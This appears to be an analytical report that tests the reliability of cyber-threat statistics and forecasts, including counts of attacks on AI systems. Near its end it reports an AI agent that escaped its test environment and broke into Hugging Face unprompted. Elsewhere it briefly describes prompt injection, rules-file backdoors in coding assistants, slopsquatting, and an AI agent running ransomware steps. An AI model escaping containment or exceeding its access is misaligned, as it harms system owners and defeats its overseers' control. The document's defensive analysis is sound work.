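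In earlier annual reports, IC3 explained the gap. Its ransomware figure left out lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, as well as the cost of hiring outside specialists to repair the damage. Some victims reported no loss, which lowered the total further, and the figure excluded attacks that victims reported only to an FBI field office. The low average for 2025 suggests that the same limits still apply. If an American insurer refused to pay a ransom but lost $2 million because its claims handlers couldn't work, IC3 might count the complaint but record no loss.

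The loss table is therefore a poor guide to what ransomware costs a company. It is more useful for fraud, where the loss is usually a payment shown on the victim's bank statement. The table also depends on who files complaints. People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints in 2025 and reported $7.7 billion in losses, but very few of them run databases that attackers could hold for ransom.

Security Point Break (2026) describes ransomware and data breaches as the main cyber threats to critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, dams and power plants, in the FBI's 2025 report. This is much closer to ENISA's assessment than the FBI's overall loss table is. The two FBI rankings are from the same year but differ because they cover different victims.

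Changes over a single year can be misleading in the smaller categories. Data breach complaints fell from 3,727 in 2023 to 3,204 in 2024, then rose to nearly 4,000 in 2025, according to CU Times' *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025* (2026). The 2025 total was 24% higher than in 2024 but only about 6% higher than in 2023.

DDoS attacks barely appear in the FBI's rankings. In past reports, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has included them in its definition of a botnet complaint (a botnet is a group of machines controlled by an attacker). A company whose website was briefly slow also has little reason to file a complaint with the FBI. But hacktivists publicise their attacks, which makes the attacks easy for ENISA's analysts to find.

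### Ransomware, data breaches and DDoS under each measure

| Measure | Ransomware | Data breach | DDoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA 2025, share of incidents | About 11% | About 2% as a type of cybercrime, but 68.6% of intrusions led to one | 76.7%, in first place |
| ENISA 2026, share of incidents | Part of the 29% with a financial motive | Mostly part of the same 29%, with no overall share in the headline figures | 51.3%, in first place |
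| ENISA's assessment of impact, both editions | Highest in the short term | No separate rank | Low, despite the large numbers |
| NCSC severity grade | Depends on the effect on the UK | Depends on the effect on the UK | Depends on the effect on the UK |
| FBI complaints, 2025 | 3,611 | 3,963, plus 67,456 for personal data | No separate category |
| FBI reported losses, 2025 | Just over $32 million, outside the top ten | $435 million, in eighth place, plus $1.3 billion for personal data, in fourth | Outside the top ten |

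## How reliable are the figures behind the rankings?

ENISA takes most of its incidents from public reports, so its percentages depend on what attackers announce, victims admit and investigators discover. Some of these percentages are also based on far fewer cases than a reader would guess.

### The 60.4% figure

In the executive summary of the 2026 edition, ENISA calls the exploitation of vulnerabilities a prevalent way of gaining unauthorised access, and puts 60.4% in brackets after it. It would be natural to conclude that three in five break-ins in the EU used a software flaw. But the base for the percentage appears only on page 11, in a sentence that Hinton quotes. ENISA could identify the intrusion vector, the way the attacker first got in, in just 5.2% of the unauthorised access cases, and the 60.4% applies only to those. The numbers of cases are therefore

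$$8{,}257 \times 0.395 \times 0.052 \approx 170 \quad\text{and}\quad 170 \times 0.604 \approx 102.$$

ENISA knows of about 102 break-ins that used a vulnerability, or 1.2% of all the incidents in the edition. It doesn't know how the attacker got in for roughly 3,090 other break-ins. The true share of break-ins that used a vulnerability could therefore be anywhere from 3%, if none of those did, to 98%, if all of them did.

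The main problem with ENISA's sample is that it contains only cases that somebody managed to explain, and Hinton argues that vulnerabilities are easier to identify than stolen passwords. A known flaw has a catalogue number, a warning from the supplier and a history of patches, while a thief who logs in with a real password looks much like an employee. The sample's size is a smaller problem, since 170 cases picked at random would give a margin of error of only about seven percentage points either way.

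The size of this bias matters a great deal. Let $s$ be the true share of break-ins that used a vulnerability, and let $r$ be how many times likelier investigators are to identify the route when the attacker used one. Then

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{1}{r} \times \frac{0.604}{0.396}.$$

The true share is 60% if $r = 1$, 43% if $r = 2$ and 23% if $r = 5$. ENISA's figures don't show $r$, but Hinton writes that insurance claims suggest a smaller role for vulnerabilities, and warns insurers that they could ask customers too much about patching and too little about passwords.

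CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, says in its *Threat Landscape Report 2025* that seven of the nine significant incidents it responded to that year began with a vulnerability. Nine incidents are too few for a useful percentage, and EU institutions aren't typical organisations. But CERT-EU worked on these incidents itself, so it had a much better chance of finding out how the attackers got in than an analyst relying on news reports. The figure supports a narrower claim, that flaws in internet-facing software often lead to serious incidents.

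The documented attacks on AI products don't settle the question either. JADEPUFFER got in through an unpatched flaw in Langflow, while the thieves in the Salesloft Drift case used stolen tokens. The 102 cases aren't a good enough reason for the insurer to neglect either patching or protecting tokens.

The 2025 edition gave very different figures for intrusion vectors, with phishing at about 60% and vulnerabilities at 21.3%. It didn't state how many incidents these percentages covered. They also mix attempts with successful break-ins. Boutemeur and colleagues write that about 27% of the phishing cases led to an intrusion, compared with nearly 70% of the vulnerability cases. Out of every 100 cases, that gives

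$$60 \times 0.27 \approx 16 \text{ by phishing} \quad\text{and}\quad 21.3 \times 0.70 \approx 15 \text{ by vulnerability}.$$

Phishing and vulnerability exploitation were almost level among confirmed intrusions. Phishing may still have been ahead, because ENISA didn't know what followed in the other 73% of phishing cases. The percentages for vulnerabilities in the two editions have different bases, so the apparent jump from 21.3% to 60.4% isn't a trend.

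### Changed categories

The apparent rise in unauthorised access from 0.4% to 39.5% came from a change of category. For a fair comparison, the table adds the 2025 edition's "intrusion" and "unauthorised access" figures. It also converts ENISA's percentages into approximate numbers of incidents. The first two rows classify incidents by type and the last two by motive, so the same incident can be counted in both pairs.

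| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS | 76.7%, or 3,739 | 51.3%, or 4,236 | +13% |
| Break-ins | 18.2%, or 887 | 39.5%, or 3,262 | +268% |
| Financial motive | 13.4%, or 653 | 29.3%, or 2,419 | +270% |
| Espionage | 7.2%, or 351 | 5.9%, or 487 | +39% |

Recorded break-ins rose by a factor of about 3.7, but this probably overstates the increase in attackers' activity because ENISA also widened its tracking of cybercrime. Espionage, like DDoS, fell as a share of the total but rose in number.

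A rough calculation shows how much the wider tracking could have lowered the DDoS share. Suppose the number of financially motivated incidents had stayed at 653. The 2026 total would then have been about 6,490, and the DDoS share

$$\frac{4{,}236}{6{,}490} \approx 65\%.$$

On that assumption, growth in recorded financial crime accounts for about 14 points of the 25-percentage-point fall in the DDoS share. Wider tracking of cybercrime can't explain much more than that, and it explains less if some of the growth reflected an actual rise in crime.

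The 2024 edition, the one before these two, recorded 11,079 incidents, more than 46% of them DDoS attacks, according to the software security company Socket. ENISA's total then fell by more than half in the next edition and rose by 69% in the one after, while the DDoS share went from 46% to 77% and back to 51%. ENISA introduced a revised method in August 2025, just before the middle edition, which is a likelier explanation for the fall than a sudden drop in attacks.

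ENISA discloses the changes between its last two editions and cautions that more reporting of a threat doesn't necessarily mean more attacks. Boutemeur and colleagues had already written in the 2025 edition that increased reporting can simply reflect the audience's interests.

### Attacks that nobody announces

Hacktivists and ransomware groups publicise their own attacks, but espionage can take years to become public. The break-in at the Czech foreign ministry, for example, dates from 2022, but the EU, NATO and the Czech government didn't respond publicly until May 28, 2025. An analyst counting 2022's incidents at the end of that year would probably have missed it.

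Unrecorded espionage probably doesn't change ENISA's ranking by number of incidents. If the 2026 edition recorded only a third of espionage incidents, the true number would be about 1,460 and their share about 16%, still well behind financial crime. ENISA would have to have missed about four out of five espionage incidents for espionage to match financial crime. A ranking by harm could change much more easily, since a single campaign inside a foreign ministry may matter more than a thousand attacks that slow down websites.

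Vague reports cause a smaller problem. A news story may describe the victims only as "private companies" or place them only in "Europe". A company may also work in several sectors. Analysts then choose one sector or record it as unknown. ENISA considers it highly likely that some error remains, so small differences between sectors don't mean much.

### What leak sites leave out and what they add

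Most ransomware groups run a leak site to put more pressure on their victims, according to *Analyzing Concentration, Temporal Routines and Targeting in Public Ransomware Leak Site Data* (Müller and Yannikos, 2026). These sites are convenient for analysts because anyone can count the names on them, but the groups themselves choose whom to list.

Counts based on leak sites can overstate ransomware because criminal groups can invent victims or exaggerate what they did to real ones. Even a real data theft may not involve encryption. In September 2025, an attack on the software supplier Collins Aerospace disrupted at least seven large European airports, and ENISA confirmed that it was ransomware. The Everest group claimed to have broken into the company and taken data on 1.5 million passengers, but denied using ransomware. Another intruder may have been in the same systems at about the same time,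 so someone who counted Everest's claim as a ransomware attack could have blamed the wrong attacker, even though ransomware was used.

Leak sites also undercount ransomware attacks, because groups normally leave out victims who pay. *UK Ransomware Trends*, a review of the first half of 2024 by the security company JUMPSEC, cites a pharmaceutical company's $75 million payment to the Dark Angels group, which went unnoticed for months. The firms that help victims can't supply the missing figures. Curated Intel's *The Difficulties and Dubiousness of Darkweb Data Leaks Sites* (2022) explains that contracts require some of them to keep attacks secret, and that firms which negotiate ransoms know only about the groups their own clients are dealing with.

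Dutch data gives an idea of how many victims pay. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that 28% of 430 victims from 2019 to 2022 said they had paid, with a median payment of €35,000. Suppose leak sites list every victim who refuses to pay and none who pays. ENISA's roughly 530 ransomware incidents in the 2025 edition would then stand for

$$\frac{530}{1 - 0.28} \approx 740$$

real attacks. If half of the 530 claims were false, the answer would be about 370. The 28% is itself uncertain, because it comes from victims who went to the police or hired a specialist, and those who paid quietly may have done neither.

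Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, tried to measure the hidden attacks. They compared police reports, the records of incident response companies and leak sites for Dutch businesses between 2019 and 2023. Their method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. If two lists contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ attacks and $m$ attacks are on both, the simplest estimate of the total is

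$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose the police know of 40 attacks, leak sites name 30 victims, and 10 attacks are on both lists. The estimated total is 120 attacks (40 × 30 ÷ 10). Together the lists contain 60 different attacks, so an estimated 60 more are on neither.

This works only if being on one list doesn't affect an attack's chance of being on the other. Ransomware attacks probably don't meet that condition, because a company that refuses to pay may be more likely both to call the police and to end up on a leak site. That would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. With a third list, researchers can detect and partly correct for such links.

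The January 2025 draft of *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* estimated 138 attacks on large Dutch companies between 2019 and 2022, or about 35 a year. Hinton reports that the Netherlands had 4.7% of the EU ransomware claims in ENISA's 2026 edition. That share of the 530 incidents in the 2025 edition would be only about 25 Dutch attacks in a year, on organisations of every size. The comparison is very rough because the years and definitions differ, but it suggests that ENISA's count is too low for the Netherlands, even if some of the claims in it are false.

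Police figures also miss attacks that victims don't report. *Negotiating, Paying, and Reporting After Ransomware Victimisation* found that most people who had never been attacked said they would contact the police, but fewer than one in three victims had done so. Among those who hadn't, some had solved the problem without the police, and others thought the police couldn't help.

### The wrong footnotes in the 2025 edition

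ENISA has corrected the 2025 edition twice, in December 2025 and January 2026. Both entries in the log history at the end of version 1.2 read only "References edited".

The likely reason is in heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which draws on reporting by the magazine Der Spiegel. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, found that many of the links in two ENISA reports from October and November 2025 didn't work. In one report, 26 of the 492 footnotes (about 5%) were wrong. Some of the links seemed never to have existed, rather than to have broken when a website changed. One supposedly led to a Microsoft page about a Russian group and had "APT29" in its address, although Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard. A language model guessing the address could easily have made this mistake.

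ENISA admitted "deficiencies" and took responsibility for them. It blamed human error and told Der Spiegel that it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, replied that clicking each link once would have caught the errors. Linus Neumann of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, called the affair embarrassing for an agency that Europe relies on for expertise.

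The wrong footnotes don't show that the incident counts are wrong. The 76.7% for DDoS comes from ENISA's own collection of incidents, not from a cited source. The errors matter more for claims that ENISA took from others, because readers can't check those claims if they can't open the source. They also make the counts harder to trust, because ENISA publishes percentages without listing the incidents behind them. Readers have to assume that its analysts classified the incidents more carefully than they checked the links.

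In a disclaimer at the start of the 2026 edition, ENISA writes that it used AI "in a limited capacity" to help collect and process data, that experts checked all of the results, and that AI wrote none of the text. It adds that every reference worked when the report was published, though leak sites and forums may since have disappeared.

The disclaimer is much better than saying nothing, and its promise about working links addresses the earlier failure. But the role ENISA now describes for software could affect the figures more than light editing could. Anyone can find a dead link by clicking on it, but no outside reader would notice if software put a data breach in the wrong category, or counted the same attack twice because two news sites described it differently. The disclaimer doesn't give the number of errors the experts found, which would be the most useful thing to know.

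### EuRepoC's severity scores

The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC) is a research project led by Heidelberg University, with funding from the German foreign ministry and the insurer Allianz. It concentrates on politically relevant attacks and records far fewer than ENISA. It scores the intensity of each attack using factors such as how long a service was down and how sensitive the stolen data was.

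*2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) counted 179 operations against EU targets in 2025, down from 211 in 2024. Their average intensity fell from 2.8 to 2.6, and the number at the two highest levels, 5 and 6, fell from 18 to 11. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about $\sqrt{18 + 11} \approx 5$ between two counts this small, so the drop of 7 isn't strong evidence that attacks became milder.

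The number of targets rose, however, from 357 to 388. Operations hit an average of 1.7 targets in 2024 and 2.2 in 2025. Rottinger and colleagues connect this with attacks on suppliers, such as the theft of the Salesloft Drift tokens and the ransomware attack on the Swedish IT supplier Miljödata. ENISA also reports growing attacks on suppliers, but the two accounts aren't fully independent, because Rottinger and colleagues cite ENISA on this point.

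The figures differ most on ransomware. EuRepoC recorded 41 ransomware attacks in EU countries in 2025, about a thirteenth of the 530 that ENISA's percentages imply for the twelve months to June 2025. EuRepoC doesn't count claims on leak sites, only attacks made public in some other way, so its figure should include very few invented attacks but must leave out a great many real ones. The true number is probably much closer to ENISA's figure, given the Dutch estimate.

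ENISA and EuRepoC also rank sectors differently. Among critical infrastructure in the EU, EuRepoC's researchers found the most incidents in transport (18), followed by health (15). Health isn't among ENISA's five most affected sectors. Neither list is wrong, but ENISA's includes thousands of small DDoS attacks. EuRepoC's order could change after one bad month, because even its top sector had only 18 incidents.

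The two agree on DDoS. The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) was also the most active attacker in EuRepoC's data, and Rottinger and colleagues note that few of its attacks caused long outages. They describe an exception, a DDoS attack on the French postal service, La Poste, that made its websites, parcel tracking and online banking intermittently unavailable just before Christmas 2025.

Severity scores also have gaps. Rottinger and colleagues call the threat from the December 29, 2025 attack on Poland's energy network unprecedented, but the attack hardly affected the statistics because the defenders stopped it. The EU figures leave out an April 2025 attack that opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam, because Norway isn't a member. EuRepoC also depends on public reports, so it has the same difficulty with espionage as ENISA. Its researchers think the true number of victims of Chinese operations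 is probably much higher than their data shows. Reports on such operations often describe a campaign against one piece of software without naming the victims, so EuRepoC has to record broad sectors instead of organisations.

### Which statements survive?

DDoS is the most common type of recorded incident, but it may not be the most common type overall. In the 2026 edition, ENISA recorded 4,236 DDoS incidents and 3,262 break-ins. If it missed three break-ins for every ten it recorded, including them would bring break-ins about level with the DDoS count. It seems quite likely that ENISA missed that many, because many ransomware victims keep quiet, though some DDoS attacks also go unreported.

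ENISA's judgment that ransomware does more harm than DDoS in the short term is better supported. The 2025 edition includes 370 to 740 real ransomware attacks, so for the judgment to hold, the average one would need to do five to ten times as much harm as the average DDoS attack. That is easy to believe, since EuRepoC found that few of NoName057(16)'s attacks caused long outages. The comparison with espionage remains open because so much of the evidence emerges years later.

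Claims about change over time are the least reliable. The figures can't establish whether attacks on the EU are increasing. ENISA's total rose by 69% between its last two editions, after it changed what it collects, while EuRepoC's fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025.

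## Do the rankings count attacks on AI systems?

Neither of ENISA's last two threat landscapes has a category for attacks on AI systems. Some of these attacks are probably counted under other categories. When thieves used Salesloft Drift's tokens in August 2025, for example, an analyst would most likely have recorded a data breach or an attack on a supplier, and neither label shows that the tokens belonged to an AI chat agent. The JADEPUFFER attacks, the break-in at Hugging Face and the Binance theft are among the best-documented cases, but they are too recent for the 2026 edition, which covers calendar 2025.

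### What ENISA writes about AI

The 2025 edition has a short section called "Predictable use of AI", which is mostly about how attackers use AI. Boutemeur and colleagues also discuss AI as a target. Besides poisoned models and the Langflow flaw, they mention two ways of attacking developers who use AI coding assistants. In the "Rules File Backdoor", an attacker hides instructions in the configuration files that assistants such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot read. In "slopsquatting", an attacker publishes a malicious package under a name that coding assistants tend to make up, then waits for a developer to install it.

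The section mixes attacks that criminals have carried out with weaknesses that researchers have demonstrated, such as EchoLeak, which has no known victim. It gives no incident count for either, so ENISA's statement that misuse of AI tools is more common than attacks on AI systems seems to be a general impression from public reports.

The edition does sort some threats by the technology involved. Mobile devices account for 42.4%, the web for 27.3%, operational technology (the computers that control machinery) for 18.2% and supply chains for 10.6%. The remaining 1.5% is weak evidence that attacks on AI are negligible, because ENISA doesn't state how many cases these percentages cover. They would fit a total of just 66 cases (28, 18, 12 and 7, with one left over), though a larger total could also produce them. The web group might also include attacks on internet-facing AI servers.

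The 2026 edition has no chapter on AI systems. In the executive summary, ENISA describes criminals, state-linked groups and propagandists building AI into their operations. AI appears only once in the key findings of ENISA's press release, in a prediction that attackers will use it more.

### The OECD's incident monitor

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents based on news reports. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury or damage to property. This definition is meant for harm caused by AI, so it doesn't fit attacks on AI systems well. On a strict reading, it would exclude the alleged theft of Novo Nordisk's models, because no AI system caused the theft.

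Software does much of the classifying in the OECD monitor. In its entry on ENCFORGE, both the summary and the explanation of why the event counts as an incident are labelled "AI generated". According to the explanation, the harm has already happened because ENCFORGE destroys models and datasets, which are property. But the only documented live run was probably on a decoy with no models to destroy. A careful human editor might have called the event a hazard, the OECD's term for something that could plausibly lead to harm.

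The page carries a notice that the entry should not be reported as the OECD's official view, but anyone who counts entries will still count this one as an attack that destroyed AI models. The entry's tags cover the industry, the type of harm and who was affected, but none distinguishes attacks on AI from attacks that use it.

The monitor also depends on what journalists hear about. ENCFORGE received plenty of coverage, but if the insurer found a false clause in its vector index and deleted it, no newspaper would know.

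### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. Its case studies divide an attack into steps and match each step to a method in the catalogue. Outsiders can submit cases, and MITRE decides which to publish.

Some of the cases are real incidents, and others are exercises in which researchers attacked a system to show that it could be done. In one incident, in 2016, Twitter users provoked Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting racist messages. The exercises include PoisonGPT, in which researchers altered an openly available model to give a false answer and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Counting all the cases together would overstate the number of real attacks.

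ATLAS is useful for learning how attacks work but can't show how common they are. It includes cases because they illustrate a method, so the hundredth theft of an access key from an AI server would add little. Victims also have to be willing to let outsiders study what went wrong, and many companies aren't.

### CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue has a stricter test. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a public identification number, there is reliable evidence that someone has used it in an attack, and there is a clear remedy, such as a patch. US civilian federal agencies then have to deal with the flaw by a deadline.

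The catalogue lists at least three flaws in Langflow, including the one JADEPUFFER used. EchoLeak also has an identification number, but it wouldn't qualify for the catalogue without evidence that attackers had used it.

A listing is good evidence that attackers have used a flaw, but it doesn't show how often, so Langflow's three entries can't be read as a count of attacks. CISA lists flaws by supplier and product and doesn't mark which products are for AI, so readers have to know already that Langflow is one of them. If attackers reach a model through a flaw in an ordinary web server, the catalogue will list only the web server.

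Many attacks on AI systems don't need a numbered flaw. The thieves in the Drift case needed only stolen tokens. A claimant who hid instructions in a letter to the insurer would be exploiting a general weakness of language models, for which CISA can't list a patch.

### IBM's survey of breached companies

Asking companies directly should reveal some incidents that never became public. In its latest annual study of data breaches, IBM (2026) found that more than 20% of organisations had suffered a breach that targeted AI models or applications. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) gives the figure as 21%, up from 13% the year before. The headline of IBM's announcement, that one in four malicious breaches are "AI-enabled", refers instead to attackers' use of AI.

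The 21% is a share of organisations that had suffered a breach, not of all companies. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted 3,558 interviews at 602 such organisations in 16 countries about breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. If 10% of all companies suffered a breach each year and IBM's sample were typical of those companies, about 2% of all companies (0.10 × 0.21) would have an AI-related breach each year.

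There is no way to know whether the sample is typical. The researchers used their own judgment to choose which organisations to approach, and they say they reached too many with mature security programmes. This could bias the result in either direction, since a good security team is more likely to notice tampering with a model but also more likely to prevent it. The researchers also didn't test whether the organisations that declined to take part differed from those that agreed.

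The answer also depends heavily on what counts as an AI-related breach. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes it as one that compromises AI systems, training data or infrastructure, which is broad enough to include the Drift case. But 43% of the organisations reported a security incident involving shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. At least 22% of the sample therefore had a shadow AI incident without reporting a breach of a model or application. For example, an employee who pastes customer records into an unapproved chatbot leaks data without anyone attacking an AI system.

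The rise from 13% to 21% is weak evidence of a trend. IBM first studied AI security in the previous edition (IBM, 2025). In that edition, another 8% of organisations weren't sure whether their AI had been compromised, according to Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline*. If all of them had been compromised, the share would already have been 21% in 2025. Ponemon also studies a different group of organisations each year.

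The two most common causes of the AI-related breaches, at 27% each, were compromised connections (such as plug-ins and other applications) and badly configured cloud services. These ordinary weaknesses played a part in between 27% and 54% of the breaches, depending on how many organisations named both. This fits the documented cases, in which most intruders got in through unpatched software or stolen credentials and didn't have to manipulate a model.

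IBM's cost figures for each type of AI attack are much less reliable. ComplexDiscovery reports average costs of $6.07 million for model inversion, $5.89 million for prompt injection and $4.37 million for breaches through connected applications and plug-ins. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs training data by querying a model. But 21% of 602 organisations is only about 126, and 27% of those is 34. The averages for the less common attacks must come from even fewer. In a group of 34, one breach that cost $50 million instead of $5 million would raise the average by $1.3 million, most of the gap between prompt injection and plug-ins. The researchers also estimated the costs instead of taking them from the companies' accounts.

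IBM has a commercial interest in the results. It sponsored, analysed and published the study, and ComplexDiscovery points out that IBM also sells the identity, encryption and automation products that the findings favour. The web page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) presents the results alongside advice to control AI agents' identities and strengthen data security. The advice may be good, but it deserves some suspicion because it comes from a company that sells such products.

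For example, 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. This is weaker evidence that access controls prevent breaches than it seems. Only 40% of the whole sample had applied such controls to AI models and data, so most of the other organisations may have been little better protected. A company that has just had a breach is also likely to conclude that its controls weren't good enough.

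One advantage of the survey over ENISA's reports is that it covers ransomware and AI-related breaches at the same organisations. Ransomware was nearly twice as common, at 39%. The two can overlap, and the sample has the problems described above, but this is some evidence that ransomware is still the more common problem for companies that suffer breaches.

### The missing attack rate

To know how likely an attack is, the insurer needs the number of AI systems in use as well as the number of attacks. The figures in this table are invented:

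| | Systems in use | Recorded attacks | Attacks per 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants, last year | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| AI assistants, this year | 6,000 | 30 | 5 |
| Mail servers, this year | 100,000 | 300 | 3 |

Attacks on AI assistants tripled, but the number of assistants grew sixfold, so the risk to each one halved. Mail servers suffered ten times as many attacks as assistants this year, so a ranking by number of attacks would put them far ahead, even though an individual assistant was more likely to be attacked than an individual mail server.

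The records also miss some attacks, so a better estimate is

$$\text{attack rate} = \frac{\text{recorded attacks}}{\text{share of attacks recorded} \times \text{systems in use}}.$$

If half of the attacks on mail servers are recorded but only a tenth of those on assistants are, this year's actual rates are 6 per 1,000 mail servers and 50 per 1,000 assistants. The rate for assistants is then about eight times the rate for mail servers, although the difference in recorded rates is small.

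None of the sources above gives the number of AI systems in use, which is needed to calculate how often they are attacked. ENISA, the OECD, MITRE and CISA collect incidents or flaws, and IBM's figures don't show how many organisations use AI. If 50% of the organisations in IBM's 2025 study used AI models, and 80% of those in the 2026 study did, about 26% of AI users would have had an AI-related breach in each year (13 ÷ 50 and 21 ÷ 80). Wider use of AI would then explain the whole increase from 13% to 21% of all organisations studied.

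A trade association could produce a better figure than any of these by asking every member, breached or not, how many AI systems it ran during the year and how many of them had a security incident. The survey would have to define "AI system" and "security incident" carefully, and it would still miss attacks that nobody noticed.

### What a general ranking can tell the insurer

General rankings are still useful to the insurer because its assistant shares storage, accounts and networks with the company's other systems. ENISA's judgment that ransomware does the most short-term harm therefore applies to the assistant too. CERT-EU found for the second year running that flaws in internet-facing software gave attackers their highest-impact way in, and an AI server that accepts outside traffic can have such flaws.

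The same is true of attacks through suppliers. Pogorelec reports that the incidents in ENISA's 2026 edition included compromised software packages, libraries and browser extensions. AI projects typically depend on a lot of other people's software. In late 2024, attackers took over several companies' extensions for the Chrome browser, and Boutemeur and colleagues note that AI-related extensions were among the main targets. ENISA reasonably treats that campaign as a supply-chain attack, but a reader looking for threats to AI products could easily miss it.

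The rankings are much less useful for attacks on the model itself. They can't show whether prompt injection is more common than data poisoning, or whether either is rarer than ransomware. A successful prompt injection may leave no trace except an ordinary-looking email from the assistant's own account. The attacker has no reason to announce it and the insurer might never notice, so ENISA's analysts would have very little chance of recording it. The lack of such cases in their figures is therefore weak evidence that the insurer's assistant is safe from these attacks.

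## How does attackers' use of AI change the forecasts?

The rankings cover past attacks, so the insurer also needs forecasts to protect its assistant over the next few years. The NCSC's recent forecasts are largely about how attackers will use AI. In November 2026, the agency judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical national infrastructure by 2028.

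### How the NCSC makes a forecast

The NCSC's analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources, according to NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), an assessment that looks ahead to 2028. They express their conclusions in words of estimative probability. The words come from a scale that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for the UK government's intelligence analysts, has fixed for all of them:

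| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

"Highly likely" therefore leaves a 10–20% chance that no such attack happens. Headlines tend to omit this uncertainty. For example, the headline of NCSC's own news release, *Cyber chief* (2026), describes the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and gives no probability.

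Outsiders can't check the classified part of the evidence behind the NCSC's forecasts. When the government published the previous forecast in May 2025, the minister Pat McFadden called it a declassified intelligence assessment, Tech Monitor reported, but it left out the underlying intelligence. The best available test of a new forecast is how the agency's earlier ones turned out.

The 80–90% also applies to the whole country. Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that the UK has 1,000 critical infrastructure organisations and that each has the same independent chance $q$ of suffering such an attack by 2028. For an 85% chance of at least one attack,

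$$1 - (1-q)^{1000} = 0.85, \quad\text{so}\quad q \approx 0.0019.$$

Each organisation would have about a 0.2% chance, or one in 530. Real organisations differ greatly in how exposed they are, but an event can be nearly certain to happen somewhere in a country even if most organisations there will never experience it.

### The 3AM attacks on schools

Whether the forecast comes true will depend partly on how "AI-powered malware" is defined. A narrow definition covers only malicious programs that query a model while they run, while a broad one also includes programs that a model wrote or operated. The ransomware group 3AM's attacks on UK schools show how much the definition matters.

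*Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the security company Bitdefender's findings on a ransomware attack. Apart from the program that encrypted the files, the attacker used only legitimate tools, most of them built into Windows. This technique, called "living off the land", makes an intruder harder to spot because administrators use the same tools every day. A person seems to have chosen the objectives. An AI agent then carried out the repetitive steps, read the results and retried whatever failed.

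The evidence for the agent comes from the attack's commands. One called the web interface of Veeam, a widely used backup product, with a port and login method that don't match Veeam's documentation. Bitdefender's researchers think this is typical of a model writing from memory. A hurried person could make the same mistake once, so the pattern of quick retries across the attack is probably stronger evidence.

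This attack counts as AI-powered malware only on the broad reading, because the encryption program was apparently ordinary and the AI was used to get it into place. JADEPUFFER's June attack also counts on the broad reading. The forecast hasn't come true yet on either reading, since schools aren't part of the UK's critical national infrastructure. But the same method would work against a water company with similar weaknesses, so 80–90% looks reasonable on the broad reading, and perhaps a little low.

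The call to Veeam, the backup software, should concern the insurer because ransomware groups often try to destroy backups before they encrypt anything. An agent can look for backup software as easily as for model files.

### How the earlier forecasts turned out

The NCSC's first forecast on this subject, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out in January 2024 and covered the period to 2025. It estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers at each stage of an attack. The NCSC expected novices to gain most in phishing and other social engineering, and nothing in lateral movement. It assumed no breakthrough in "transformative AI" and advised readers to keep that assumption under review. The forecast did not cover threats to AI systems.

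By 2026, AI agents were moving between machines by themselves. The 2024 forecast covered only the period to 2025, so this doesn't make it wrong, but it would have badly misled anyone still planning by it in 2026.

The next forecast, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), did cover AI systems. It judged that the spread of AI through the UK's technology "almost certainly" gave attackers more to attack, and that they would almost certainly exploit this. It listed direct and indirect prompt injection, software flaws and supply-chain attacks as ways to get through an AI system to the systems connected to it. Attackers have since done this. JADEPUFFER went through Langflow to reach a database server, and the Binance thieves used the company's AI tool to reach its wallet systems.

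The NCSC also judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) reports that agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, had already seen AI making intrusions more efficient when they issued a joint statement on June 22, 2026. The NCSC is part of one of those agencies, so this isn't independent confirmation, but the field cases also support the judgement.

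The forecast has been least accurate on automation. The analysts thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models found an unknown flaw, escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and nobody had told it to. This seems to count as an automated advanced attack, even though no criminal was behind it. An "unlikely" event should still happen about three times in ten, so one case doesn't prove the analysts were careless. They had also written that technical surprise was likely.

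The analysts expected AI to increase the frequency and intensity of cyber threats, but the number of nationally significant incidents in the UK fell from 204 to 80 in the year to August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028*. Such counts vary a lot from year to year, and the forecast period isn't over, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance alone. AI could be making attackers more capable without yet increasing the number of serious incidents in the UK.

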